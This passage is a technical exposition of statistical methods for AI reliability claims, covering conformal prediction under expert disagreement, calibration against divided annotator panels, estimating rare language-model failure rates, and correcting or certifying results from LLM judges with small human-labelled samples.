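2. Draw m labels for each patient from that distribution.
3. Compute the nonconformity score of every drawn label, which gives mn scores.
4. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈m(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
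5. For a new patient, return every answer that scores no higher than q.

With 99 patients, ten labels each and a 90% target, q is the 900th smallest of 990 scores.

If m is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction and the usual guarantee holds, but coverage varies with the random draw. Larger values of m make coverage steadier, especially with few calibration patients, but they break exchangeability. If m is 10, each calibration patient contributes ten scores that resemble each other because they share a photograph, while the new patient contributes only one. Swapping the new score with one of the ten would change the joint distribution.

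The rank argument still works for each draw separately. Take the j-th label of every patient, and for an answer with score s let

pⱼ = (1 + number of those n scores that are at least s)/(n + 1).

For the right answer, this is a p-value, meaning that it is α or less with probability at most α. The method keeps an answer if the average of its m p-values exceeds α. An average of p-values is not always a p-value, but it is α or less with probability at most 2α, so coverage is at least 1 − 2α.

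The factor of 2 can be derived as follows. Let h(p) be 2 − p/α for p below 2α and zero above. Whenever the average p-value is α or less, h of the average is at least 1, so the chance of a miss is at most the expected value of h at the average. Since h is convex, that expected value is at most the average of the expected values of h(pⱼ). For a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value of h is the area of a triangle with base 2α and height 2, which is 2α.

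A miss rate of 2α requires some p-values to be large when others are small. This doesn't happen when the p-values come from labels drawn for the same patients. With many patients, each pⱼ is close to the share of all future cases that score at least s, so the p-values are nearly equal and their average is close to any one of them. In experiments, coverage was close to 1 − α.

To prove a tighter guarantee, Stutz and colleagues reserve r of the calibration patients, draw one label for each and use this sample to estimate the distribution of the average p-value. They then use that estimate to convert the average into a valid p-value, adding a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2r)) for estimation error. For independent draws, coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ).

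The margin can make the sets larger than necessary. With r = 500 reserved patients, δ = 0.01 and a 90% target, it is 0.073, which raises coverage to about 97%. With fewer than 265 reserved patients and the same δ and target, the sets contain every answer. The average p-value never rises as an answer's score rises, so this step in effect sets a new threshold on the score. It seems simpler and better to set that threshold by applying the ordinary conformal rule to the reserved patients, with one label each, which guarantees 1 − α coverage without a margin.

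### The dermatology study

The skin classifier's three most probable answers included the voted label for 72.6% of patients, so Stutz and colleagues chose a similar coverage target, 73%. Sets calibrated on voted labels reached this target for those labels but contained only 62% of expert opinion. The shortfall averaged about 10 percentage points over 100 random splits of the data. Some sets left out conditions that the experts considered likely, including melanoma in one example.

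Monte Carlo calibration with ten labels per patient raised coverage of expert opinion to 73% and increased the average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. Coverage of the vote rose by about as much, to roughly 83%. Both methods use the same scores and differ only in the threshold, so setting a higher coverage target for the vote would have produced much the same sets, but choosing that target would have required the individual opinions.

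### A version built on e-values

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) avoids the factor of 2 by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative random quantity with a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

The e-value is the new case's score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores. Dividing every score by that average gives n + 1 ratios that add up to n + 1, and exchangeability means they have equal means, so each has a mean of 1. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on each other. With m labels per case, the program therefore keeps every answer whose average e-value is below 1/α, and coverage is at least 1 − α.

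For a 90% target, the program drops an answer only if its score reaches about ten times the average. If the score is 1 minus the probability, it can't exceed 1, so when the average is above 0.1, every set contains every answer. Gauthier and colleagues instead use minus the logarithm of the probability, which has no upper limit.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10H, which adds labels from about 50 people per image to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The test used the 857 images for which at least two labels each had 10% or more of the votes. With a 70% target, the e-value sets had about 90% coverage and were larger than the p-value sets, which had about 70% coverage. To guarantee 70% coverage with the p-value method, a user can set α to 0.15, which would give about 85% in practice. That is closer to the target than the e-value method's 90%, so the advantage of e-values here is so far only theoretical.

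### Ambiguity and error

The value of the extra answers depends on why the experts disagree. A photograph may fit both eczema and psoriasis, in which case asking more dermatologists won't settle the matter. Or the four who said psoriasis may have made a mistake, in which case the right target is the one correct label and their answers are noise.

In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated prediction sets on the labels of a single CIFAR-10H annotator, about 5% of which were wrong, and tested them against the majority vote. The sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, against a target of 90%. Random labeling errors usually fit the model's predictions badly, so they have high scores and raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger.

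This is the reverse of the dermatology result. Sets calibrated on votes are too small for individual opinions, and those calibrated on individual opinions are larger than needed for the vote. Neither experiment shows which target is right.

Einbinder and colleagues conclude that users can normally ignore label noise, but they found an exception that matters in medicine. Coverage fell in a simulation where they relabelled cases of the rarest class as the most common one, as might happen when annotators mistake rare abnormal cases for normal ones.

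Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, give a formula that covers both directions. They set a separate threshold t for each class. For melanoma, let F(t) be the share of patients with melanoma whose score for that answer is at most t, and let F̃(t) be the same share among patients with the label melanoma. Calibration sets F̃(t) to about 1 − α, but the actual coverage is F(t). The sets are too wide if

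Δ(t) = F(t) − F̃(t)

is positive on average, and too narrow if it is negative.

Suppose the target is 90% and a fifth of the lesions labeled melanoma are really moles. Moles tend to get high scores for melanoma, so perhaps only 60% of them are at or below the threshold. If F is the share of real melanomas at or below the threshold, then 0.9 = 0.8F + 0.2 × 0.6. This gives F = 97.5%, which is above the target, so the sets are wider than necessary.

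Suppose instead that doctors label a fifth of melanomas as moles because they look like moles. The melanomas still labeled as melanoma in the calibration set are the easy ones, and the threshold covers 90% of those. If it covers only 30% of the mislabeled ones, coverage for melanoma patients is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

Sesia and colleagues can estimate Δ and correct the threshold if they know how often each label stands for each true class. They can realistically know this when someone has scrambled the labels on purpose to protect privacy. On CIFAR-10H, the correction gave smaller sets that kept their coverage. But it assumes that errors depend only on the true class, not on the image. That assumption fails in the second melanoma example, where the error is more dangerous than in the first.

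### Calibrated probabilities without a single right label

Computing expected calibration error (ECE) requires deciding which answers count as right. Suppose experts split 60 to 40 in favour of eczema on each patient in a group. If the majority vote counts as right, a program that gives eczema a 60% probability has an ECE of 40 percentage points, and a program that gives it 100% has an ECE of zero. If the answer of a randomly chosen expert counts as right, the first program has an ECE of zero and the second has an ECE of 40 points.

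Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, cite Baan and others' argument that expected calibration error (ECE) is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree. They still use ECE, but compute it against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers. This makes ECE well-defined, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel out, so they also use the Brier score and log loss to compare the model's probabilities with the full spread of answers.

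In a simulation with three groups of cases, annotators agreed on two groups and split 70 to 30 on the third. Temperature scaling fitted to majority-vote labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against the answers of randomly chosen annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%. On the split cases, the vote always goes to the majority answer, so more confidence in that answer always reduces the log loss against the vote.

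The remedy is to fit the temperature to the annotators' answers instead. The table gives the ECE against the answers of randomly chosen annotators, for one network per dataset. The ChaosNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the last two datasets contain images of skin lesions.

| Dataset | Annotations | Fitted to votes | Fitted to one random annotation per case | Fitted to all annotations |
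|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Real, about 51 per image | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI | Real, 100 per sentence pair | 10.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| ISIC 2019 | Simulated, 9 per image | 18.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| DermaMNIST | Simulated, 5 per image | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Calibrating with one annotation per case worked about as well as using all of them, provided the annotator was chosen at random for each case. With enough cases, the average log loss on these single labels is close to the average over all labels. A clinic with a fixed budget can therefore have each calibration image labelled once, by a randomly chosen doctor, and spend the money saved on more images.

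A more flexible correction fitted to all annotations gave an ECE 55% to 87% lower than temperature scaling fitted to votes. When Tao and colleagues fitted the flexible correction to votes instead, it usually did slightly worse than temperature scaling, so the choice of labels mattered more than the method's flexibility.

They also tried a method for developers who have only the voted answers. It spreads part of each label evenly over all the classes, and the size of that part is the model's average doubt about the voted answer. A model's doubt is not always a good guide to how much people disagree, and the results varied by network. On ISIC 2019, the method cut one network's ECE from 18.7% to 9.3%, but another's only from 17.0% to 15.5%, compared with 7.1% using all annotations.

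The medical results are weaker evidence than the other two. For ISIC 2019, the researchers simulated labels using a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. An image diagnosed as melanoma got the label melanoma 73% of the time and mole 14% of the time, however typical or unusual it looked. The experiment shows that the methods can recover a spread of opinion that they built in. Real disagreement varies from image to image, and Tao and colleagues recommend repeating the test on chest X-rays that several radiologists have read.

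### Comparing models against a divided panel

Disagreement also affects which model looks best. Lionetti and colleagues count an X-ray that three of five radiologists call abnormal as 0.6 of an abnormal case and 0.4 of a normal one. They compared four image networks on medical photographs and X-rays, and replacing majority votes with these fractions changed the ranking on several tasks. The new rankings were also more stable when they resampled the annotations. With only four networks, a small difference in scores can change the order, so the comparison shows that the choice of labels matters but not how often it would change a hospital's decision.

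*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 chest X-rays, each with votes from five radiologists on nine findings. Three other radiologists matched the majority vote about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% of the time when they split 3 to 2. The 63% is close to what a simple model predicts. If 60% of radiologists favour one answer, another radiologist has a 60% chance of giving that answer. A coin flip would match the majority 50% of the time.

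A weak model can therefore look as good as radiologists on split cases. For spotting medical devices such as tubes, the three radiologists had an F1 score (which reflects both missed findings and false alarms) of 0.98 on unanimous cases. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. On 3-to-2 cases, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while four models averaged 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. A good score on unanimous cases is still weak evidence of how a model will do on difficult ones, where a doctor is more likely to want help.

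### The panel's opinion or the patient's condition

If the calibration labels are expert opinions, the guarantee applies to what an expert would say. Stutz and colleagues consider this the best one can hope for when nobody has observed the true conditions.

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) presents a method that returns a set of distributions containing the experts' whole distribution of answers with probability 1 − α. The score can be the total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions. If the threshold is 0.2 and the program predicts 60% eczema, the set includes distributions in which 40% to 80% of the experts choose eczema. Each case has a single distribution as its label, so the ordinary rank argument applies. On ChaosNLI, average coverage met or exceeded the target. The sets are hard to compute and display when there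 are more than a few possible answers. If only a few experts label each case, the guarantee covers the shares observed among them, not the shares in the whole profession.

The best argument for trying to cover the patient's actual condition, rather than the experts' opinions, is that treatment acts on the disease. Ten dermatologists can all mistake an unusual melanoma for a mole. A prediction set containing only "mole" would then cover all their opinions, and the patient would go untreated. More opinions based on the same photograph wouldn't fix this.

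The case for using expert opinion as the target is strongest when no test could settle the question. Whether one sentence implies another, or whether a rash is moderate or severe, depends partly on how competent people use the words. Even for a disease that a test can confirm, expert opinions are available for ordinary patients, while lab results exist mainly for patients whose doctors were already worried. A doctor who sees a minority diagnosis in the prediction set also learns that a colleague might disagree, which could be a reason to order a test.

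Biopsies can connect coverage of expert opinion to coverage of the actual condition. If a randomly chosen expert disagrees with the biopsy for a share e of patients, sets with 90% coverage of expert opinion contain the biopsy result for at least 90% − e of patients, which is only 65% when e = 25%. A more informative check is whether biopsies find melanoma in about 30% of the lesions that 30% of dermatologists call melanoma. If these shares matched for every diagnosis, including among patients with similar photographs, the sets would cover the condition as often as they cover expert opinion.

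The patients in such a study would have to be sampled randomly, or with known probabilities so that researchers can reweight the sample. Doctors usually biopsy suspicious lesions, which are not exchangeable with the rest. A biopsy result is also partly a matter of opinion, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement between observers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

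Following patients over time gives evidence that depends less on anyone's reading of an image. If a lesion that most experts called a mole later spreads, they were wrong. But follow-up can take years, and some patients never return. Also, once a surgeon has removed a lesion, nobody can observe whether it would have spread.

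## When few answers or none can be checked

A developer can calibrate on labels even when they are disputed. But some claims have hardly any labels, because failures are too rare to observe or each answer is expensive to check. Other claims have no answer that anyone can look up.

### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose a company wants to claim that its coding assistant leaks a password at most once in a million answers. If each answer fails with probability p, then n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this equals 5%:

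p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such trials. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n. A good model can also fail this test. An assistant that fails once in ten million answers, a tenth of the claimed limit, has only a 74% chance of completing three million trials without a failure.

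*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of exact limit to the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. It uses the two-sided version, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n at 95% confidence after zero failures. The lower limit is zero in that case, so the one-sided limit of 3/n is enough for a safety claim.

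They also compute a lower limit on the rate of harmful replies that needs no confidence level. A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could write, so the true rate is at least the sum of the probabilities of the harmful replies that a search finds. This limit can refute a safety claim but not support one, because that would take a low upper limit, which would require listing harmless replies that together have nearly all the probability.

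The 3/n limit assumes that the trials are independent and that their prompts resemble what users will ask. Running 100 prompts 30,000 times each gives three million trials but little information about other prompts.

### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Running three million trials is often impractical, so researchers sample in a way that makes failures more common, then correct the estimate for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from an unsafe version of the model. They weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model is to write it relative to the unsafe version. With 500 samples, they can estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no failures.

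Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, extrapolate along a line. In their main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Fine-tuning has made this failure rare. When the original and fine-tuned models are sampled 2,000 times each, there are typically no failures, so the samples can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

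The method reverses what the fine-tuning did. For each possible next token, it computes

log p_a = log p_original + a(log p_original − log p_tuned) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting a = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and a = 0 the original, while larger values exaggerate the old behaviour. At a = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The token probabilities of those 124 answers also show how fast the logarithm of the failure rate is changing with a at that point. If this slope is s, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is

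(124/1,024) × exp(−5.5s).

This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in a from a = 4.5 down to a = −1. The formula makes the log-odds between any two tokens linear in a, but the log failure rate of whole answers need not be. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the slope. With a slope of s = 1.7, it is about one in 100,000, and a slope 10% lower would make it 2.5 times as high.

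Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. One of the other four was only an eighth of the true rate, and underestimates are the dangerous errors for a safety claim. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried reweighting the same failures. This method does not rely on a straight line, but it misses kinds of failure that the exaggerated model seldom produces. In one task, the reweighted estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 80.

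The evidence comes from one eight-billion-parameter model tested on short coding tasks. In every test, direct counting found at least five failures, so the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. A company that used the method to claim a failure rate of one in a million would be extending the line beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

A model's failure rate also differs between prompts, and the model may be far more likely to fail on the worst prompt among a billion than on any prompt in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that the model misbehaves on each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to estimate p for the worst prompt in a much larger set. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number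 of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 0.000001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.0001. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 has p = 0.002 and the worst of 100,000 has p = 0.017.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They tested increases of up to a thousandfold, but the new prompts always came from the same source as the old ones. That would no longer be true if attackers adapted their prompts to the model. Unlike the 3/n limit, neither method of extrapolation has a finite-sample guarantee.

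### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

When failures are common enough to observe but people are slow to mark them, a company can have a judge, another language model, mark most of the answers. Let TPR be the share of bad answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of good answers that it flags. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge flags a share

TPR·θ + FPR·(1 − θ).

With θ = 5%, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, the judge would mark 14% of outputs as failures on average, so using its uncorrected rate as the estimate would nearly triple the apparent failure rate.

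Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2023, corrects the judge with a small random sample that people have also marked. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

θ̂ = (share flagged in the large set) − (average of judge's mark minus human mark in the small set),

where a mark is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the judge flags 14% of 10,000 answers, and flags 14 of another 100 in which people found five failures, the estimate is 14% − 9% = 5%. It is unbiased for any sample size, however bad the judge, because the same bias enters both terms and cancels.

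Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, rearranges the equation for the flagged share to get θ = (flagged share − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). Chen and colleagues prove that it has higher variance in large samples than prediction-powered inference. They also analyse a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a number chosen to minimise variance. The table uses their formulas to give standard errors, in percentage points, for a 5% failure rate, 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a judge that catches 90% of failures.

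| Estimate | Judge flags 10% of good answers | Judge flags 1% of good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Tuned version | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.8 | 1.3 |

With the worse judge, the company would get a better estimate by ignoring the 10,000 extra marks than by using the basic method. That judge disagrees with people on 10% of answers, twice the failure rate, so the correction adds more noise than the large sample removes. The tuned version helps, but only about as much as 33 more human labels would.

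### Certifying a failure rate with a judge

An estimate of 5% does not show that the true rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the question into a hypothesis test. Let α now be the highest acceptable failure rate. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at least α. If the judge is better than chance, this is equivalent to the judge flagging at least a share

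α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

of the answers. The company estimates TPR and FPR from the human-marked sample, which contains n₁ bad answers and n₀ good ones, and certifies the model if the judge flags less than

c = α′ − 1.645 √( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ).

Here n_J is the number of judge labels, and 1.645 is the normal quantile for a 5% chance of certifying a model that is exactly at the limit. The terms under the root account for random variation in the judge's count and for errors in the estimates of TPR and FPR.

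Suppose α = 0.05, TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.1, and there are 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, five of which are failures. (Five failures can't give an estimated TPR of exactly 0.9, but this hardly affects the result.) The converted limit α′ is then 0.14, the root is 0.030, and c is about 0.09. The judge flags 10% of good answers, so it would flag about 10% of a flawless model's answers. That is above c, so even a flawless model could not be expected to pass with this judge and sample.

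Even an unlimited number of judge labels would raise c only from 0.090 to 0.091. About 94% of the variance comes from estimating FPR on 95 good answers, so the company needs more human labels. About 155 would raise c to 0.10.

Even then it might do better without the judge. Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the judge improves the test only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/θ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − θ)] / (θ(1 − θ)).

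For a model that fails 2% of the time, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 4.8. Roughly 250 human labels would give an 80% chance of certifying that this model's failure rate is below 5%, while a test that relies on the judge would need about 1,150. If the human labels show no failures, 59 are enough.

According to the paper's abstract, the method gives finite-sample control of the chance of certifying an unsafe model, but the theorem only limits this chance to 5% plus terms of order 1/√n_J, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀, with no stated constants. With five failures, 1/√n₁ is 0.45, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The normal quantile is also an approximation. Feng and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest exact binomial limits for small samples and rare failures.

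The approximation can be clearly wrong. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 flags all five failures 59% of the time, and the formula then treats its TPR as exactly 1, with no uncertainty. This does little harm in the worked case, where summing the probabilities of the possible counts gives about a 3% chance of certifying a model that fails 5% of the time. The test is therefore conservative for these numbers, but the calculation doesn't guarantee the same for others.

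In their experiments, prediction-powered tests were usually better at certifying good models. They defend their own test mainly for checking whether a judge is good enough, and the worked example supports this use.

### Bounded error rates and random audits

With few human labels, the estimates of TPR and FPR can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ, TPR and FPR together by maximum likelihood, but restricts TPR and FPR to 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels. If the judge flags all five failures in the human-labelled data, the equal-tailed interval for TPR is 0.71 to 0.98, so the estimated TPR cannot be 1.

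The restriction adds some bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with other methods, and a version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30%. This helps estimate a failure rate, but not certify that the rate is below a threshold. Two independent 75% intervals both contain the true values only about 56% of the time, and a low average error does not limit the chance of passing an unsafe model.

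Random audits can give an exact guarantee without any assumption about the judge. In the method of Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, a program sees each answer and the judges' marks, then sends the answer to a person with a probability π that it chooses and records. Let f be the program's prediction of the human mark Y. In its simplest form, the answer contributes f to the average if nobody audits it, and

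f + (Y − f)/π

if someone does. Suppose f = 0.1 and π = 0.2. A failure contributes 0.1 + 0.9/0.2 = 4.6 when audited and 0.1 otherwise, which averages 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1. A good answer contributes −0.4 or 0.1, which averages 0. The expected contribution is therefore always the human mark, however poor the prediction. A good prediction only reduces the noise.

The method finds an interval by betting against every possible value of the failure rate, as in the exchangeability test described earlier. It rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied their starting capital by 20. With probability at least 95%, the true value is never ruled out, so the company can check the interval after every answer and stop when it is narrow enough.

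The guarantee requires that the answers be independent draws from one distribution and that each answer's probability of being audited be at least some known minimum above zero. If a company never audits answers that the judge rates as safe, no calculation can reveal the failures among them.

The program sends people more of the answers whose human marks it expects to be hard to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 random human labels if the company fixes the number in advance and looks only once. Being able to stop at any time therefore adds more labels here than the judges save.

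### Testing a training procedure

All these methods evaluate one trained model. A company that retrains its model every month may want to claim that its training procedure reliably produces good models, which is much harder to show. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish the error rate of one trained model from the average error rate of the models that a procedure produces from random training sets of n cases. They consider tests that can run the procedure any number of times, on real or invented data, but cannot analyse how it works.

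Suppose the company has N = 10n labelled cases, enough for ten training sets, and wants to certify that its training procedure has an average error rate below 5%. Suppose also that the procedure produces a perfect model unless the training set contains a case of some very rare kind, which makes the model always wrong. If 5% of training sets contain such a case, the average error rate is 5%. But there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the company's data contain no such case, and then every experiment on those data gives the same result as it would for a flawless procedure.

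A test that wrongly certifies the flawed procedure at most 5% of the time can therefore certify a flawless one at most 0.05/0.60, or about 8%, of the time. In general, for a loss between 0 and B and a limit τ, Luo and Barber prove that the chance of certifying a procedure with average loss R is at most about

0.05 × (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n),

where R_max is the largest average loss that any model could have on the data. For a loss with no upper limit, it is never above 5%, which is no better than certifying at random.

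Cross-validation can't get around this. A nearly optimal test is to split the data into separate batches, train one model on each, and test each model on a single case. With R = 0, R_max = 1 and τ = 5%, certifying a flawless procedure with certainty takes about 59 batches. This is the same zero-failure limit as before, except that each trial now requires a whole training set. If each model needs 10,000 training cases, the company needs about 590,000.

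It also doesn't help to assume that the procedure is stable, meaning that removing one training case changes the predictions little on average, unless the stability is very strong. With very strong stability, all the trained models have almost the same error rate, so testing one of them is enough. None of this matters to a company that will use only one model, because it can test that model on held-out cases.

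### Claims with no available answer

Sometimes not even a small sample of correct answers is available. The outcome of a forecast for 2060 will not be known in time to guide a decision today. When a model writes a long technical argument that its checkers lack the skill to assess, their marks may be wrong in the same direction as the model. Correcting the judge with those marks would calibrate it to the checkers' opinion, as with the panels of doctors above.

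Consistency checks can still expose errors. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a claim A and 0.5 to not-A, the two add up to 1.2, so at least one must be wrong. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the sum of the two squared errors whether A is true (from 0.34 to 0.32) or false (from 0.74 to 0.72).

With many such pairs, one can measure miscalibration without knowing any of the answers. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so half of all the claims are true. If the stated probabilities average 0.6, they are too high by 10 percentage points on average, and the expected calibration error over the true answers is at least that large. Similar checks apply to related claims. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2060, and two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone.

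Passing these checks does not show that the probabilities are right. A model that gives 0.99 to A and 0.01 to not-A is consistent even if A is false, and so is one that gives 0.5 to every claim and its negation. Developers who train a model to pass consistency checks may therefore remove the contradictions without correcting the underlying errors.

Peer prediction is meant to encourage honest reports by comparing different people's reports with each other. In the version Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the organiser uses each person's report to predict someone else's, then pays that person according to the prediction's score under a proper scoring rule.

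Suppose half of all proofs are flawed, and each of two checkers independently gets the right impression 80% of the time. A checker who thinks a proof is flawed should expect the other to think so too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, up from 50% before reading it. If the checker reports "flawed", the organiser predicts a 68% chance that the other will report the same. That prediction is correct if the other checker is honest, so honesty then earns the best expected score.

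This works only if the organiser knows these probabilities and the checkers don't coordinate. If both always report "sound", each gets a squared error of 0.10, while two honest checkers average 0.22, so checkers can score better by skipping the work. Later versions reduce this problem by comparing answers across many questions.

Peer prediction also needs each reporter's impression to be related to the truth. Two language models trained on similar text may share a misconception, and the scheme then rewards both for repeating it. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that different language models often make highly correlated errors.

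For mathematical claims and some claims about software, a machine-checked proof gives a much stronger guarantee. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step with a small program, so people can trust a proof that none of them could have found or followed. This requires no calibration set or estimated error rate, and it works however unreliable the proof's author is. If the checking program is correct, any formal statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms.

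People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a carelessly written theorem can be true for the wrong reason. A proof about a physical system also assumes that its equations describe the system. Proving that a controller keeps a modelled aircraft level does not show that the model matches the real aircraft.

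Bayesians argue for stating probabilities even for forecasts and other claims that nobody can prove, because people still have to act. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if a flood comes. Building it is worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above 1%, so a council that declines to build acts as if the probability were lower. Stating a number makes this judgment explicit and lets others criticise the assumptions behind it.

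The objection is that the estimate can't be tested in time. One expert can say 0.5% and another 20% without either breaking a rule of probability, and the decision depends on which is closer. A good record on one-year forecasts helps only if that skill carries over to forty-year forecasts. This is an assumption about data shift, and there are no labels from after the shift to check it against.

The same problem affects rare failures, even though trials are possible there. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, 1,000 clean trials leave a probability of 1 in 1,002 that the next answer fails. With a Beta(1, 999,999) prior, whose mean is one in a million, the same trials leave a probability of 1 in 1,001,000. That is almost the same as the prior mean, so reporting it as a finding mostly restates the assumption. A Bayesian can respond by giving results for several reasonable priors, but here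 they would range from about one in a thousand to one in a million, and only more trials could narrow the range.
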